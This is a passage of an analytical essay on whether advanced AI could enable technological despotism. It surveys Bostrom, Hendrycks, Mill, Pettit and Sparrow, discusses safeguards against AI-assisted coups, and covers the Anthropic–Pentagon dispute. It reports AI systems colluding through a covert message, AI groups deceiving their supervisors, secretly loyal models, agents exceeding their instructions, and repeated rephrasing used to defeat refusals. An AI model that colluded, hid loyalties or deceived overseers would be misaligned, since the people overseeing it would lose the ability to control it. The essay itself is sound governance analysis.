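| Type 1, "easy nukes" | Many people can cause mass destruction, and a few want to | Watching everyone closely enough to stop attacks in preparation |
| Type 2a, "safe first strike" | A few powerful states gain by attacking first | An institution that can disarm or restrain states |
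| Type 2b, "worse global warming" | A great many people each gain by doing slight damage | Rules that every state adopts and enforces |
| Type 0, "surprising strangelets" | A technology that seemed worth using has a hidden danger | More caution before anyone uses it |

The example in the last row is a physics experiment that accidentally converts the Earth into an exotic form of matter. Physicists consider the chance negligible, but their calculations can be wrong. They underestimated the yield of an American nuclear test in 1954, predicting 6 megatons when the actual yield was 15, because they had assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would not contribute. AI could create a Type 2a vulnerability if a developer had to choose between launching a superintelligence before it was safe and losing the lead to someone less careful.

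### From prevention to total surveillance

Bostrom finds milder remedies incomplete. He argues that stopping all invention would be a catastrophe and that making people kinder would help surprisingly little. He estimates that halving the number of people willing to cause mass destruction would cut the risk from technologies like easy nukes by only 5 or 10 per cent, because nobody knows whether it would take one such person or thousands to devastate civilisation. Halving their number prevents devastation only if the number required lies between the old total and the new one. If the number required is equally likely to fall anywhere on a logarithmic scale spanning three to six factors of ten, the chance of that is small. A factor of two is about 0.3 of a factor of ten, which is 10 per cent of three and 5 per cent of six.

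A general solution would therefore require extremely effective policing and strong global governance. Bostrom illustrates the policing with a "High-tech Panopticon", in which everyone wears a neck tag fitted with cameras and microphones. AI examines the recordings and passes anything suspicious to human officers, who can question the wearer or send police or a drone. If the system cost about $140 per person a year, it could cover the whole world for less than 1 per cent of world output. Global governance would have to make every state take part, because a single state that refused could shelter someone who released a deadly pathogen.

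Bostrom also doubts that waiting for a clear warning would be safe. A scientific article might make mass destruction easy within days, whereas the surveillance system would take years to build. The superpowers recognised the danger of nuclear war throughout the Cold War but failed to get rid of their weapons. Governments could build the system in advance and leave it mostly unused, but Bostrom acknowledges that this "turnkey totalitarianism" would carry its own risk.

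These remedies would largely meet two conditions of technological despotism, single command and full reach. They neither require nor rule out the third, unaccountability. Bostrom writes that, as far as his hypothesis is concerned, one superpower dominant enough to impose safety on everyone else would in theory be enough.

However, he does not conclude that the world should build any of this. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. The hypothesis gives a reason for stronger surveillance and global governance, but he declines to judge whether it outweighs the reasons against them. One of those reasons is that supporters of a harmful ideology could take over a world government and prevent anyone from ever trying an alternative.

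In a note, Bostrom describes how rulers could cause the devastation themselves by killing much of their own population, once AI police and robot workers meant they no longer feared revolt or economic ruin. He adds that the same machines would often also weaken their motive for the killing.

### The danger of many holders

Simple arithmetic shows why wide access to a dangerous technology worries people. Suppose that n people or organisations hold it, and that each has a yearly probability p of causing a catastrophe, through malice or by accident. If they act independently, the chance that at least one of them does so in a given year is

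1 − (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>

With p = 0.0001, a single holder would cause a catastrophe about once in 10,000 years on average. The table shows the effect of adding holders, with no defence and with defences that stop 99 per cent of catastrophes.

| Holders (n) | Yearly chance, no defence | Yearly chance, 99% stopped |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 0.0001% |
| 100 | 1% | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | 63% | 1% |
| 1,000,000 | Almost 100% | 63% |

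The problem remains even if everyone means well. If thousands of scientists each decide whether a dangerous discovery is safe to publish, at least one is likely to misjudge the risk, and a single publication makes the discovery public even if all the others withhold it.

The result depends heavily on the holders failing independently. If all 10,000 used copies of one AI system, and only a flaw in that system could cause the catastrophe, they would fail together or not at all. The yearly chance of catastrophe would then be 0.01 per cent instead of 63 per cent, though a failure would involve all 10,000. Real holders would fall between these extremes, since they would share some flaws but have their own enemies and accidents.

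Defence matters even more. Stopping 99 per cent of catastrophes makes 10,000 holders as safe as 100 undefended ones. If that leaves a yearly risk of 1 per cent, the chance of at least one catastrophe over a century is still 63 per cent. Defences would have to keep improving, especially if the number of holders kept growing.

The calculation may also overstate the safety of a central authority, because one government may contain several holders. Bostrom cites Daniel Ellsberg, a former American nuclear war planner, who claimed that for much of the Cold War the authority to launch nuclear weapons extended several ranks down the chain of command. Even more officers were physically able to launch them. At one point during the Soviet coup attempt of August 1991, the plotters held all three of the country's nuclear briefcases. Obedient machines could replace the officers, but one person would then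 control everything the machines could do.

Let q be the yearly probability that a central authority causes a catastrophe, and d the fraction of catastrophes that defences would stop if many people held the technology. Central control is safer only if

q < 1 − (1 − p(1 − d))<sup>n</sup>

With 10,000 holders and p = 0.0001, central control would be safer for any q below 63 per cent if there were no defences, but only for q below about 1 per cent if defences stopped 99 per cent of attacks. Supporters of a central authority tend to assume that attackers have the advantage, so d is low, and that a ruler with no rivals would be fairly safe. Critics expect defences to improve and consider an unaccountable ruler dangerous. Nobody has measured q or d for technologies that don't exist yet, so the inequality cannot settle the dispute.

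### Could a balance between AI systems last?

Advocates of central control expect defences to fail against AI that can improve itself. A rifle gives its owner limited power, and past balances of power lasted partly because nobody could invent new kinds of weapon very quickly. Advanced AI might invent them quickly and also design its own more capable successor. An attacker would need only one method that worked, so defenders would have to prepare for every kind of attack, including kinds that nobody had imagined. If striking first brought a decisive advantage, the most ruthless holder of such an AI might win.

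Mutual deterrence might keep the peace for a while, but each new weapon could upset it. To stop people from building such weapons, somebody would have to monitor computers and factories everywhere, and the monitoring would have to become more intrusive as smaller sites became able to build them. Distributing AI widely could then require the surveillance that distribution was supposed to prevent. Alternatively, the strongest AI system could keep the others in check, but whoever controlled it could overrule everyone else. Some advocates add that holding power securely would make the ruler better, but the argument about balance does not depend on this.

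Competition might also displace people without any attack. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that natural selection will operate on AI systems if they vary, later systems resemble earlier ones, and some spread more than others. An AI agent that obeys the rule "don't get caught breaking the law" has more options than one that never breaks it, so it may earn more and attract imitators. Firms also drop human checks that slow them down. In war, commanders might well give weapons more autonomy despite believing that this carried a 10 per cent chance of losing control of them, if they also believed that refusing meant certain defeat.

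Hendrycks allows that unprecedented global coordination could prevent this kind of competition. A single authority is one way to coordinate, and it could remove the pressure on generals to keep up with a foreign enemy. But it would not necessarily return decisions to people, because a ruler might hand those decisions to AI for his own convenience. He would also depend on many AI agents, which could still compete with each other to some extent. Hendrycks points out that agents can distort the goals of whoever delegates work to them. He cites a case from human government in 2010, when one American agency urged people to eat more cheese while another urged them to eat less of the fat it contains.

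### Defences that grow with the threat

Defence has kept up with technology better than the argument for a single authority might suggest. In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (2024), the physicist Michael Nielsen observes that individuals have become far more powerful over the past four centuries, yet violence between people has gradually fallen. One common explanation is that institutions, shared norms and empathy improved quickly enough to outweigh the new dangers. Nielsen treats safety as something a society can supply well or badly, and he doubts that markets will supply enough of it.

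Whether an invention is catastrophic also depends on what people have already invented. A pathogen that would kill millions in one population might do little harm in an immune one. This gives governments a reason to pay for protective technologies first, such as disease monitoring and air filtration. Bostrom recommends this too, although he thinks it cannot solve the problem if attack remains much easier than defence.

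Nielsen also sees dangers in wide access. He expects people to discover "recipes for ruin", instructions cheap and simple enough for a small group to do catastrophic damage, and he thinks superintelligence would speed this up. Some recipes might defeat every plausible defence, and the only protection would then be to suppress the research that led to them. He also argues that making AI obedient would not remove the danger, because an obedient system could serve a doomsday cult. His essay therefore supports investing heavily in defence, but not assuming that defence will always work.

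AI systems could provide some of the defense. Foresight Institute's *Welcome New Players* proposes a world of many AI systems that check one another, each too weak to dominate the rest. Hendrycks discusses a similar arrangement where cooperators band together to stop others from exploiting them. Such a coalition can use force successfully only while no member is stronger than all the others combined.

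Suppose there are 20 systems, each with a strength of 1, and one starts doubling its strength every month while the others double theirs every two months. After six months it has a strength of 64 and the others have 8 each, or 152 together, so they could still stop it. After nine months it has 512 and they have about 430 together. The others would have to notice the danger and agree to act within about eight months. If every system improved at the same rate, the others would keep their combined advantage.

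Real strength can't be measured by a single number, and a weaker coalition might still deter an attack by threatening unacceptable damage. But the example shows that the balance depends on differences in the speed of improvement, not on improvement itself. It also suggests that wide access would be much safer if no developer could secretly pull ahead.

The members would also have to be willing to stop one another. Foresight Institute describes a study by de Witt and colleagues in which an AI system with confidential bad news about a company made a harmless-looking remark about clouds on the horizon. A second AI system worked out the hidden meaning and used it to give investment advice. Keeping the systems apart does not guarantee that they won't collude, as the attack on Hugging Face showed. A group of AI systems that could deceive its human supervisors might protect its own members instead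 of the public.

Replacing this balance with a single authority could be dangerous before the authority existed, because other states might strike first to prevent it. Foresight Institute warns that expecting an AI takeover would be reason enough to strike, even if the technology turned out to be impossible. An attempt to prevent every future catastrophe could therefore create Bostrom's "safe first strike" problem, unless other states agreed to the new authority and trusted it.

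### How much power prevention needs

A regulator can stop a few kinds of act without directing everyone. Bostrom says his argument supports a capacity to suppress acts that nearly everyone condemns, and to settle international disputes that could otherwise devastate civilisation. It does not by itself support control over people's jobs, opinions or ordinary politics. He also suggests starting with narrower measures. For instance, a few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order instead of selling the machines that make it, and laboratories handling dangerous material could check their employees' backgrounds.

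Some international controls work without a world government. When Bostrom wrote, only nine states had nuclear weapons, partly because of treaties and other efforts to stop their spread, and no private group was believed to have ever had any. The Montreal Protocol succeeded in phasing out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. The nuclear record is less reassuring, because scholars disagree about how much luck it took to avoid a nuclear war. But both cases show that states can restrict a dangerous technology while remaining independent in most other matters.

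A global AI regulator could follow the same pattern. It might license the largest data centres, inspect how developers train their most capable systems, and stop work that posed a catastrophic risk. This would reduce the number of holders and strengthen defences. But the regulator would have no power to command armies, run farms or choose governments, so it would have neither single command nor full reach outside its own field. Within that field, it would be accountable if member states could cut its budget and replace its leaders, and courts could overturn its orders. It would then fall well short of technological despotism on all three conditions.

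The limits on a regulator would be hardest to maintain if the dangerous ingredients were cheap and common. Inspectors can monitor uranium plants without entering every home, but they could not control bombs made from glass and batteries that way. At present the most advanced AI is more like uranium. *All Watched Over* notes that progress in AI takes ever more computing equipment, data and power, in ever larger data centres, which are hard to hide. If better methods let a small computer do the same work, a regulator would have to inspect far more buildings to keep control. The case for a limited regulator therefore depends partly on advanced AI continuing to need large data centres, and that could change.

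Officials might also ask for more power than the danger requires. Boaz Barak, the computer scientist who wrote *All Watched Over*, works on AI safety and accepts that AI's risks are real. But he points out that there were many real Soviet spies in the United States when Senator Joseph McCarthy was hunting communists in the 1950s, and that the National Security Agency was dealing with real terrorists when it carried out the mass surveillance that Edward Snowden exposed. Barak thinks neither threat justified the loss of liberty. He favours safeguards whose effectiveness people can test, and thinks that trying to achieve perfect safety would fail and also take away people's freedom.

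Barak's examples show that the response to a real threat can be excessive. They do not show that people should refuse the same trade if the danger were as large as the death of 15 per cent of humanity, which neither spies nor terrorists threatened. The public would find it especially hard to judge whether a response was excessive in Bostrom's scenarios, because explaining the danger in detail could teach people how to cause it. A government might have to justify its most intrusive powers with evidence that it could not safely publish, and voters would have no good way to tell whether the danger required those powers or was an excuse for them.

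## Whether a benevolent ruler would be acceptable

People who cannot check a ruler's powers depend on his character. Some writers are hopeful because they think complete and secure power would make most rulers better. Others argue that even a ruler who was certain to be kind would wrong his subjects.

### Would secure power make a ruler kinder?

The hopeful argument is that a ruler with obedient superintelligent AI and no rivals would be safe in a way that past rulers, however powerful, never were. A king who lost his throne might also lose his family, so he had reason to strike at rivals first, and his courtiers had reason to flatter him. A ruler with such AI would have nobody to fear, could learn the truth by asking for it, and could make his subjects rich while giving up almost nothing. On this view, most people wish others more good than ill and behave badly mainly when they are frightened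 or competing, so a secure ruler would start out tolerable and become better over decades or centuries of honest advice.

Some historical suffering fits this account. In 1959 a Soviet regional party chief promised Nikita Khrushchev to triple meat production, then slaughtered so many animals that he crippled production in later years. He wanted to please his superior, and a ruler with accurate information would have stopped him.

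In 2026, one proponent estimated a 90 to 99 per cent chance of a good or very good long-term outcome under a single such ruler, and a 1 to 10 per cent risk of a truly horrible outcome under the people most likely to gain control. These are personal estimates without supporting data. The writer found almost no earlier analysis of the question and would prefer that nobody build such AI yet.

The risk depends heavily on who wins. Suppose 1 per cent of people are sadistic, and a sadist is k times as likely as anyone else to gain supreme power. The chance that the winner is a sadist is then

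0.01k/(0.01k + 0.99)

This is 1 per cent if k is 1, about 9 per cent if k is 10, and about 23 per cent if k is 30. Nobody knows what k is. Plotters must be willing to do things that decent people refuse to do, such as training an army's machines to secretly obey them. But a reputation for fairness has helped many people rise, because they needed supporters. AI would make supporters less necessary, so that advantage would shrink.

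Critics of the hopeful argument point to King Leopold II, who was a constitutional monarch in Belgium and an absolute ruler in the Congo. Belgians did fairly well under him, while his agents in the Congo used forced labour and terror to collect rubber. The comparison is useful because the ruler's character was the same in both places, but it doesn't isolate the effect of power, since Leopold also had a commercial motive in the Congo and may have cared less about people who were not Belgian. A ruler served by machines wouldn't need forced labour, but the critics reply that the early United States didn't need Native Americans' labour either, and still took their land. A ruler might also prefer new creatures of his own design to existing people, or impose a religion he sincerely believed in on everyone.

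A ruler safe from violence would still care what people thought of him. Many comfortable people today fear nothing worse than embarrassment and still worry about it a great deal. A despot could silence anyone who mocked him, or have his AI flatter him. He might tell his AI adviser to be "more constructive" and never think of it as asking for lies, so optimists seem too hopeful when they say he would have to request flattery openly and would remember having done so.

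Psychology experiments can neither confirm nor refute the claim that secure power improves people, because none comes close to a century of absolute rule. Experimenters usually give students a little power for an hour, for instance by letting them divide money, or ask them to remember a time when they had some. Power often makes the participants more selfish, but it may make people who care strongly about being moral less selfish. Many of the samples are small, and some well-known findings have failed to replicate. The Stanford prison experiment of 1971 is poor evidence that power makes people cruel, because the experimenters had coached the students who played guards.

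Even if the ruler would grow wiser with time, he might do so too late. He would take power just after a contest in which fear and rivalry were at their worst, and he could immediately take irreversible actions. Optimists concede that the transition could be rough. People who died in his first decade would not benefit from wisdom he gained by his second century. He might also never become wise, since people often change because something in their lives has gone wrong, and he could have every discomfort removed.

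A kind despot is possible, perhaps likely, but nobody has good grounds for relying on one. The estimate of 90 to 99 per cent also depends on what counts as good. Its author means, roughly, a future that the people living in it and thoughtful people today would approve of. A despot's contented subjects are doing well by that standard, but some philosophers deny that such people are doing well.

### Mill on the good despot

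In *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), the philosopher John Stuart Mill attacked the common saying that despotic monarchy would be the best form of government if a good despot could be ensured, calling it a "radical and most pernicious misconception of what good government is". He observed that a good despot would also have to see everything, which no king could do. AI might remove that difficulty, but Mill's main objection would still apply.

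Even if a despot managed all public business perfectly, his subjects would have no say in it, so their conclusions about it would make no difference. Mill thought that people rarely think hard about a question unless their thinking might have some effect. A few scholars would go on speculating about politics, but everyone else would leave it to the government and in time lose the ability to judge it for themselves. Self-government exercises this ability, and in the chapter *That the Ideally Best Form of Government is Representative Government*, Mill writes that any participation, "even in the smallest public function, is useful". He had in mind duties like sitting on a jury, where ordinary people have to weigh interests other than their own.

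A kind despot could allow a free press and local councils. Mill anticipated this arrangement but thought it would make the despot's position unstable. If he overruled public opinion whenever he disagreed with it, people would learn that their opinions didn't count. If he gave way to it, he would be a constitutional king and no longer a despot.

Mill offered no measurements to support his claim about what despotism does to people's minds. Most citizens of democracies take little part in politics beyond voting, and they exercise their judgement far more at work and in their families. A despot who left work and family life alone might leave people's capacities mostly intact. Those capacities would be more vulnerable if AI also did the work and made the discoveries. That loss could happen in a free society too, so despotism would not be to blame for all of it. But a free society could decide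 to keep some of the work for people, which a despot's subjects could not do without his consent.

Mill, who worked for the East India Company for more than thirty years, made a large exception for peoples he called barbarians. In *On Liberty*, he accepted despotism over them if it aimed to improve them and succeeded. A superintelligence might put all of humanity in that category. Mill's condition would still apply, however, and a government that improved its subjects would make itself less necessary. Mill also excused a temporary dictatorship in an extreme emergency, if the dictator used his power to remove the obstacles to freedom. By this standard, good hospitals and full shops are not enough to justify a benevolent ruler, because his subjects must also be growing more able to govern themselves and he must be preparing to let them.

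### Pettit's kindly master

A people might keep all its abilities under a despot, in which case Mill's objection would not apply. Philip Pettit's objection would still apply, because it doesn't depend on what the despot does to anyone.

*Digital Domination* (Hamilton, 2025) sets out Pettit's three-part definition of domination, under which one person dominates another to the extent that he can interfere, with impunity and at will, in certain choices that the other could make. Pettit's standard case is a slave whose master is kind and never interferes. The view that freedom is simply the absence of interference implies that this slave is free, which Pettit thinks is plainly wrong. The slave still has to watch his master's moods and avoid displeasing him, because the master could change his mind at any time.

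Interference can also occur without domination. A friend who locks up an alcoholic's drink is interfering, but the alcoholic may be grateful for it. A democratic state taxes people who would rather keep the money, but they can challenge its decisions and vote it out. For Pettit, interference avoids domination only if the people affected can make those in power serve their interests as they themselves judge them. A ruler who decides what is good for people and provides it does not meet this condition, even if the ruler judges correctly.

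In *Friendly AI will still be our master*, Sparrow (2023) applies the argument to superintelligence. In 1970 Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, said that if people were lucky, machines might decide to keep them as pets. Many researchers have since tried to work out how to make such machines friendly. Sparrow replies that people would still be pets even if their owner were kind. A friendly superintelligence might ask people what they wanted and do it, but it would listen only because it chose to.

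Sparrow holds that power is compatible with freedom only when it is "hostage to reason". A government has to justify itself in terms its citizens accept, and they must be able to check its power if it fails to convince them. Their ultimate check is the ability to overthrow it. A superintelligence that could defeat every attempt to limit its power would take that ability away.

Sparrow also uses what Pettit calls the eyeball test, which free citizens pass because they can look one another in the eye without fear or flattery, even if some are much richer than others. People who lived by a machine's favour would try to please it, as dogs and cats please their owners, and would find it harder to plan their lives while wondering how it would react. He concludes that a concern for freedom is a strong reason to halt research that might lead to superintelligence.

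Although Sparrow is writing about machines, every step of his argument also applies to a human despot who commands obedient machines. A kind man whose army could not refuse his orders would be just as impossible to overthrow, and people would have the same reason to study his moods.

### What welfare can outweigh

Domination may be wrong and still be worth accepting. A parent whose child is dying of a curable disease would probably prefer a master with the cure to a free government without it. Steve Wozniak, a founder of Apple, said that people would want to be the family pet and be taken care of all the time.

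Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, supports this reply with a comparison to God. If people should not want anything to exist that could interfere in their choices without their control, they should not want God to exist. Nobody could overthrow God or meet God's gaze as an equal, and if benevolence isn't enough, as Sparrow says, God's perfect goodness would not help. Yet many people hope that God exists. They must either give up that hope or admit that domination by a good enough being might not be so bad.

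The comparison is a persuasive argument against the view that freedom from domination outweighs everything else, but a much weaker reason to build a superintelligent ruler. In the account of God that Luck borrows from the philosopher Richard Swinburne, goodness follows necessarily from knowing everything and being perfectly rational. An AI's goodness would depend on whether its developers had built it properly. Nobody decides whether God exists, but people would be choosing to create the AI and could choose something else.

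The welfare argument is also weak if a freer system could deliver the same benefits. If AI can cure a disease for a despot, it can presumably cure it for an elected government, so abundance alone does little to justify despotism. Safety from catastrophe is a better justification, because elected governments might be unable to provide it without a single authority.

Another reply is that people already live under powers they cannot check. Hamilton argues that the companies behind social media and online advertising are such powers. His example is a man shopping secretly for an engagement ring, who browses in private mode so that advertisements on the couple's other devices won't reveal his plan. The company has done nothing to him, but he has changed his behaviour because of what it could do. Governments struggle to hold such companies to account because they operate in many countries and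 change their products faster than regulators can respond.

Hamilton concludes that people need ways to hold these companies to account, which is the opposite of accepting a larger power of the same kind. The companies also have far less power than a central authority would. Pettit's definition allows for this difference, since it treats domination as a matter of degree and covers only "certain choices". A social network can bury a person's posts, but it cannot imprison him, and he can complain about it elsewhere. A central authority could interfere in every choice he made and control the places where he might complain.

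### A ruler that cannot want to do harm

The most interesting reply is that developers might build an AI without the trait that matters most in the kindly master, his ability to change his mind.

In one version of this reply, an AI system cannot dominate anyone because it has no will. Hamilton attributes this to Jacob Sparks and Athmeya Jayaram, who add that automated rules leave officials less discretion and are free of human biases caused by hunger, mood or pride. But they also recognise that an algorithm could pass on the will of its creators. If a bank lets software decide who gets a loan, customers need influence over the bank's officials to challenge loan decisions. Similarly, even if a despot's machines have no will, the people they govern would still be subject to the despot's will.

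An AI ruler that made its own decisions would be a harder case. Sparrow distinguishes an AI that never happens to want to harm people from one that could not want to harm them. The first still dominates people, because it could harm them if it wanted to. He accepts that the second might leave people free, but doubts that anyone could build it. He is also unsure whether a machine with such limits on its desires would be an agent, or genuinely intelligent.

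Luck answers that last doubt well. Most people are incapable of wanting to torture a child for fun, and nobody concludes that they are not agents. So an AI that is unable to want certain things could probably still be intelligent enough to govern.

Whether a benevolent ruler would stay within its limits is a separate problem. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) discusses four possible reasons a superintelligent system would accept constraints it could overcome. What people would have to depend on differs greatly from one reason to the next.

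| Why the AI keeps to its limits | What people depend on |
|---|---|
| It values accepting limits | Its values, which they cannot correct |
| Its design makes breaking them impossible | Whoever wrote the design |
| It isn't capable enough to break them | Its never becoming much more capable |
| It reasons that keeping people's trust helps it govern well | Its continuing to think so |

An AI that stays within its limits because of its values or reasoning is still a kindly master. If it stays within them only because it is too weak to break them, it is not the superintelligence people were worried about. Only a design that makes disobedience impossible answers Pettit's objection, and Rost notes that nobody has demonstrated one for a superintelligence.

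The designers of a benevolent machine ruler would have to define what counts as harming people or serving their interests. If that definition were fixed, people would live permanently under the designers' idea of what was good for them. Sparrow warns that this would make matters worse wherever the definition was wrong, because nobody could persuade the machine to revise it. A fixed rule might not dominate anyone by itself, any more than the weather does. But the designers would have exercised the kind of unchecked power that Pettit objects to, over people not yet born.

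The design could instead require the AI to follow people's own judgement of their interests, even when they told it to stop or to hand over power. That would satisfy Pettit. But people could then overrule and dismiss the AI, so it would be answerable to them and would not be a despot. The reply therefore fully succeeds only if the ruler gives up the unaccountability that makes it a central authority.

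Partial limits would still be worth having. An AI that could never kill or imprison anyone, but decided everything else as it liked, would dominate its subjects in fewer and less important choices than an unlimited ruler. But its subjects would have to know that the limits were real, and a ruler that cannot do harm looks the same from outside as one that has not done any yet. Unless developers could prove that the limits were real in a way that others could check, people would have as much reason to be nervous as a slave with a kind master.

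### Whether an AI ruler would be worse than a human one

In *All Watched Over*, Barak discusses the idea of advanced AI as a country of geniuses in a data centre, and asks whether the ruler would be the company that owns the data centre or the AI itself. The answer makes little difference to Mill's and Pettit's objections, which apply to both. But people have more in common with a human ruler than with an AI, and this might affect whether they could ever have good reason to accept the human's authority.

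Rost argues that theories of legitimate government assume that rulers and the people they rule have roughly comparable minds. The philosopher John Rawls, for example, required governments to justify their power with reasons that all citizens could assess. A judge's opinion may run to 200 pages, but a patient reader can follow it. A superintelligence might rely on reasoning that no human could follow even with full access to it. Rost distinguishes this from reasoning that is hidden only because people lack the tools to inspect it, a problem that research might solve.

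Making better decisions would not by itself give a ruler the right to rule. Rost cites David Estlund's point that knowing more than other people does not give anyone the right to command them. A doctor may know exactly what a patient should do, but the patient can still refuse.

A more promising defence comes from Joseph Raz, who held that an authority is legitimate when obeying it helps people do what they already have good reason to do. They don't need to understand its reasoning, but they must be able to judge its record. Rost thinks a superintelligence's record would be very difficult to judge, because it could change the world so much that nobody could tell how things would have gone without it. It might also foresee and influence the figures people used to judge it.

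He contrasts this with a central bank, which is subject to several separate checks. Legislators can see whether inflation is on target, question the bank's leaders and eventually replace them. If the bank explains itself badly, the other checks still work. But they all depend on legislators understanding enough to judge the bank's work, so all would weaken together if the overseer were far less able than the institution it oversaw.

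Rost applied six tests to a superintelligence with a limited role, which humans could override and would have to renew periodically. It failed the tests of legitimacy, non-domination, limited scope, and resilience if it broke down, for reasons he considers structural. A technological despotism would have no limited role, human override or periodic renewal, so it should do worse. Rost directs an organisation that studies the governance of such systems, which gives him some interest in presenting the problem as serious, but his argument is conceptual and readers can judge it for themselves.

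One objection is that a ruler whom nobody understands was bound to fail tests drawn from democratic theory. Rost replies that the same tests gave mixed results for existing institutions such as central banks, so they don't rule out every powerful expert body. That is a fair answer, but he may underestimate how much ordinary people could judge. They would not need to follow a superintelligence's reasoning to know whether they were hungry or whether their children had survived an epidemic. Raz's defence might therefore work for simple and visible results, but fail where people could not trace the effects of the ruler's choices.

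A human despot would have only a small advantage here. His subjects could understand his reasons when he decided for himself. But if he relied on superintelligent advice, they could not follow the reasoning behind his orders, and he might not either. His advantage would therefore shrink as his AI improved.

An AI ruler might also have moral claims. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026) argue in *Artificial Persons* that an AI system could in principle meet Rawls's criteria for being a person, which are a sense of justice and a conception of the good, without being able to feel anything. They don't believe that current systems meet them, or that future ones will unless developers deliberately build them to. If one did, they would count it as a person, though what people and machines owed each other would differ from what people owe one another now.

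If an AI ruler were a person, this would complicate the plan to make it safe by design, since controlling what a person is able to want might wrong that person. Personhood would not give the AI a right to rule, however. For Rawls, a person is a full and equal member of society, and equal members have no claim to command one another. The same applies to a human despot. An AI that was not a person might be unable to wrong anyone. Its subjects could then complain only against the people who had put it in charge, some of whom might have died centuries earlier.

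## Ways to keep command divided

If nobody can safely rely on a ruler's kindness, people need ways to stop anyone from gaining complete command. In its coup report, Forethought proposes safeguards, some for AI developers and some for governments, and thinks they could make the danger very small if work on them began soon. Each blocks a particular step, such as training a secretly loyal system or putting enough weapons under one commander. Hardly any have been seriously tested. The closest case came in 2026, when Anthropic and the US military went to court after a dispute over limits on the use of Anthropic's AI.

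### Rules against helping with a coup

Developers can act first, through their model specifications. Forethought wants these to require AI systems to follow the law and refuse to help with coups. Systems that do AI research should also refuse to help anyone get around security or insert a secret loyalty. The research rule may matter most, because a chief executive who had replaced his engineers with AI would need human accomplices to train a model secretly loyal to him if the AI refused to help.

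A written rule has no effect until the developer trains the model to follow it, so Forethought recommends that several independent groups try to make the model break it. Some evidence suggests that trained limits hold in government work. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that, in the Anthropic case, the government gave evidence that the company's model, Claude, had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency. But a model's refusal to answer researchers is weak evidence that it would refuse a president, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face went well beyond what OpenAI had asked of them.

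A plotter can also keep rephrasing a request. If a model refuses 99 per cent of the time and each attempt is independent, 100 attempts have a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. Refusals would therefore protect people much better if the system also reported suspicious requests to somebody the plotter could not dismiss.

Whoever controls the specification can delete the rule, or secretly use a copy of the model that never had it. Forethought therefore wants security strict enough to keep even senior executives away from such copies. A company might require approval from staff in several departments before granting access, and send the records to an outside body. The chief executive could still dismiss staff who objected, but doing so quietly would be harder.

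### Searching for hidden loyalties

Audits are meant to catch a secret loyalty that somebody has already trained into a model. The auditors would examine the model, its training data and the code used to train it. Nobody knows how well this would work against a skilled plotter, but it need not work every time to deter one. If three teams worked independently and each had a 30 per cent chance of finding the loyalty, the chance that at least one would find it would be about 66 per cent, a risk that a chief executive might not accept. If all three teams relied on the same tools, or on data the chief executive had selected, the chance might stay close to 30 per cent.

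To counter exclusive access to advanced AI, Forethought wants developers to tell outsiders what their models can do and how they are using their computing power, so that a growing lead doesn't stay secret. It also wants them to share those capabilities with several independent bodies. A legislature whose staff could use the same AI as the president would be harder to outmanoeuvre.

Executives could submit false reports, and their employees are currently the people most likely to expose them. Legal protection for whistleblowers therefore helps, but it will help less if AI takes over the research and few employees know what the company is doing. Outsiders would then need direct access to the company's computers and records, which only a government could force it to grant.

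### Dividing an army of machines

Forethought recommends that governments buy military AI from several providers and allow no single person to direct enough of it to stage a coup.

The number of companies needed to guard against a coup depends on how much of the army a coup would require. Suppose a fifth of the machines could carry one out if the rest stood aside. A secret loyalty in one company's systems could then be enough if four companies each supplied a quarter of the machines, but not if six supplied equal shares, because each would have only about 17 per cent. However, six companies that all built on the same AI model would count as one, because a loyalty hidden in that model could reach every machine.

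A cap on how much one person can command works by making a plotter recruit more people. Suppose each commander he approaches has an independent 20 per cent chance of reporting him.

| Most that one person may direct | Commanders needed for a fifth of the army | Chance that nobody reports the plot |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2 | 64% |
| 5% | 4 | 41% |
| 2% | 10 | 11% |
| 1% | 20 | 1% |

A plotter who had appointed all the commanders would have a better chance of success than the table shows. A head of state also has authority over every general, so the cap would restrain him only if the machines rejected orders that bypassed their assigned commander. In a war, he could argue that divided control was causing deaths and have the software changed.

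*U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Arms Control Association, 2026) describes the draft defence bill that the US Senate Armed Services Committee finished on 10 June 2026. The bill would require autonomous weapons to allow human supervision, include a way to stop them, and keep records of how they selected targets. It would also bar AI from making the decision to launch a nuclear weapon. The committee also urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology, and the bill is less specific about domestic surveillance than other Democratic proposals.

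Most of these rules would do more to prevent accidents and unlawful killing than to prevent a coup. A reliable manual override, for example, makes a weapon obey whoever controls the override. But human supervisors could refuse orders, and the targeting records could help a court establish who gave an order. Enforcement might be weak, because the office that would test the systems faced a proposed budget cut of two thirds.

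### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). It later sought assurances that the military would not use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, but the Pentagon wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes. In February 2026 Anthropic rejected a demand from Pete Hegseth, the head of the Pentagon, to drop the limits. In March he declared the company a supply-chain risk under two laws, which allowed the Pentagon to exclude Claude from its contracts and require contractors to stop using the model for military work.

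Both limits affect how far power can be concentrated, because a ruler with autonomous weapons and mass surveillance needs far fewer soldiers and informers. The Pentagon's demand doesn't show that anybody wanted to be a despot. Armies reasonably want equipment that will work in battle, and an elected government has a better claim than a company to decide how its army fights. But "all lawful purposes" restrains a government only as far as the law does, and the government's own lawyers interpret the law first.

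Anthropic challenged the two designations in different courts. In August a federal judge in California ruled for the company and called one designation "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. The law behind that designation covers the risk that "any person" might manipulate a system, and the majority held that the Pentagon didn't have to show malice. Citing Claude's refusals and Anthropic's claim that a possible operation would break its terms of use, they found it reasonable to worry that a model might refuse to cooperate during active operations. The dissenting judge thought the law did require malicious intent.

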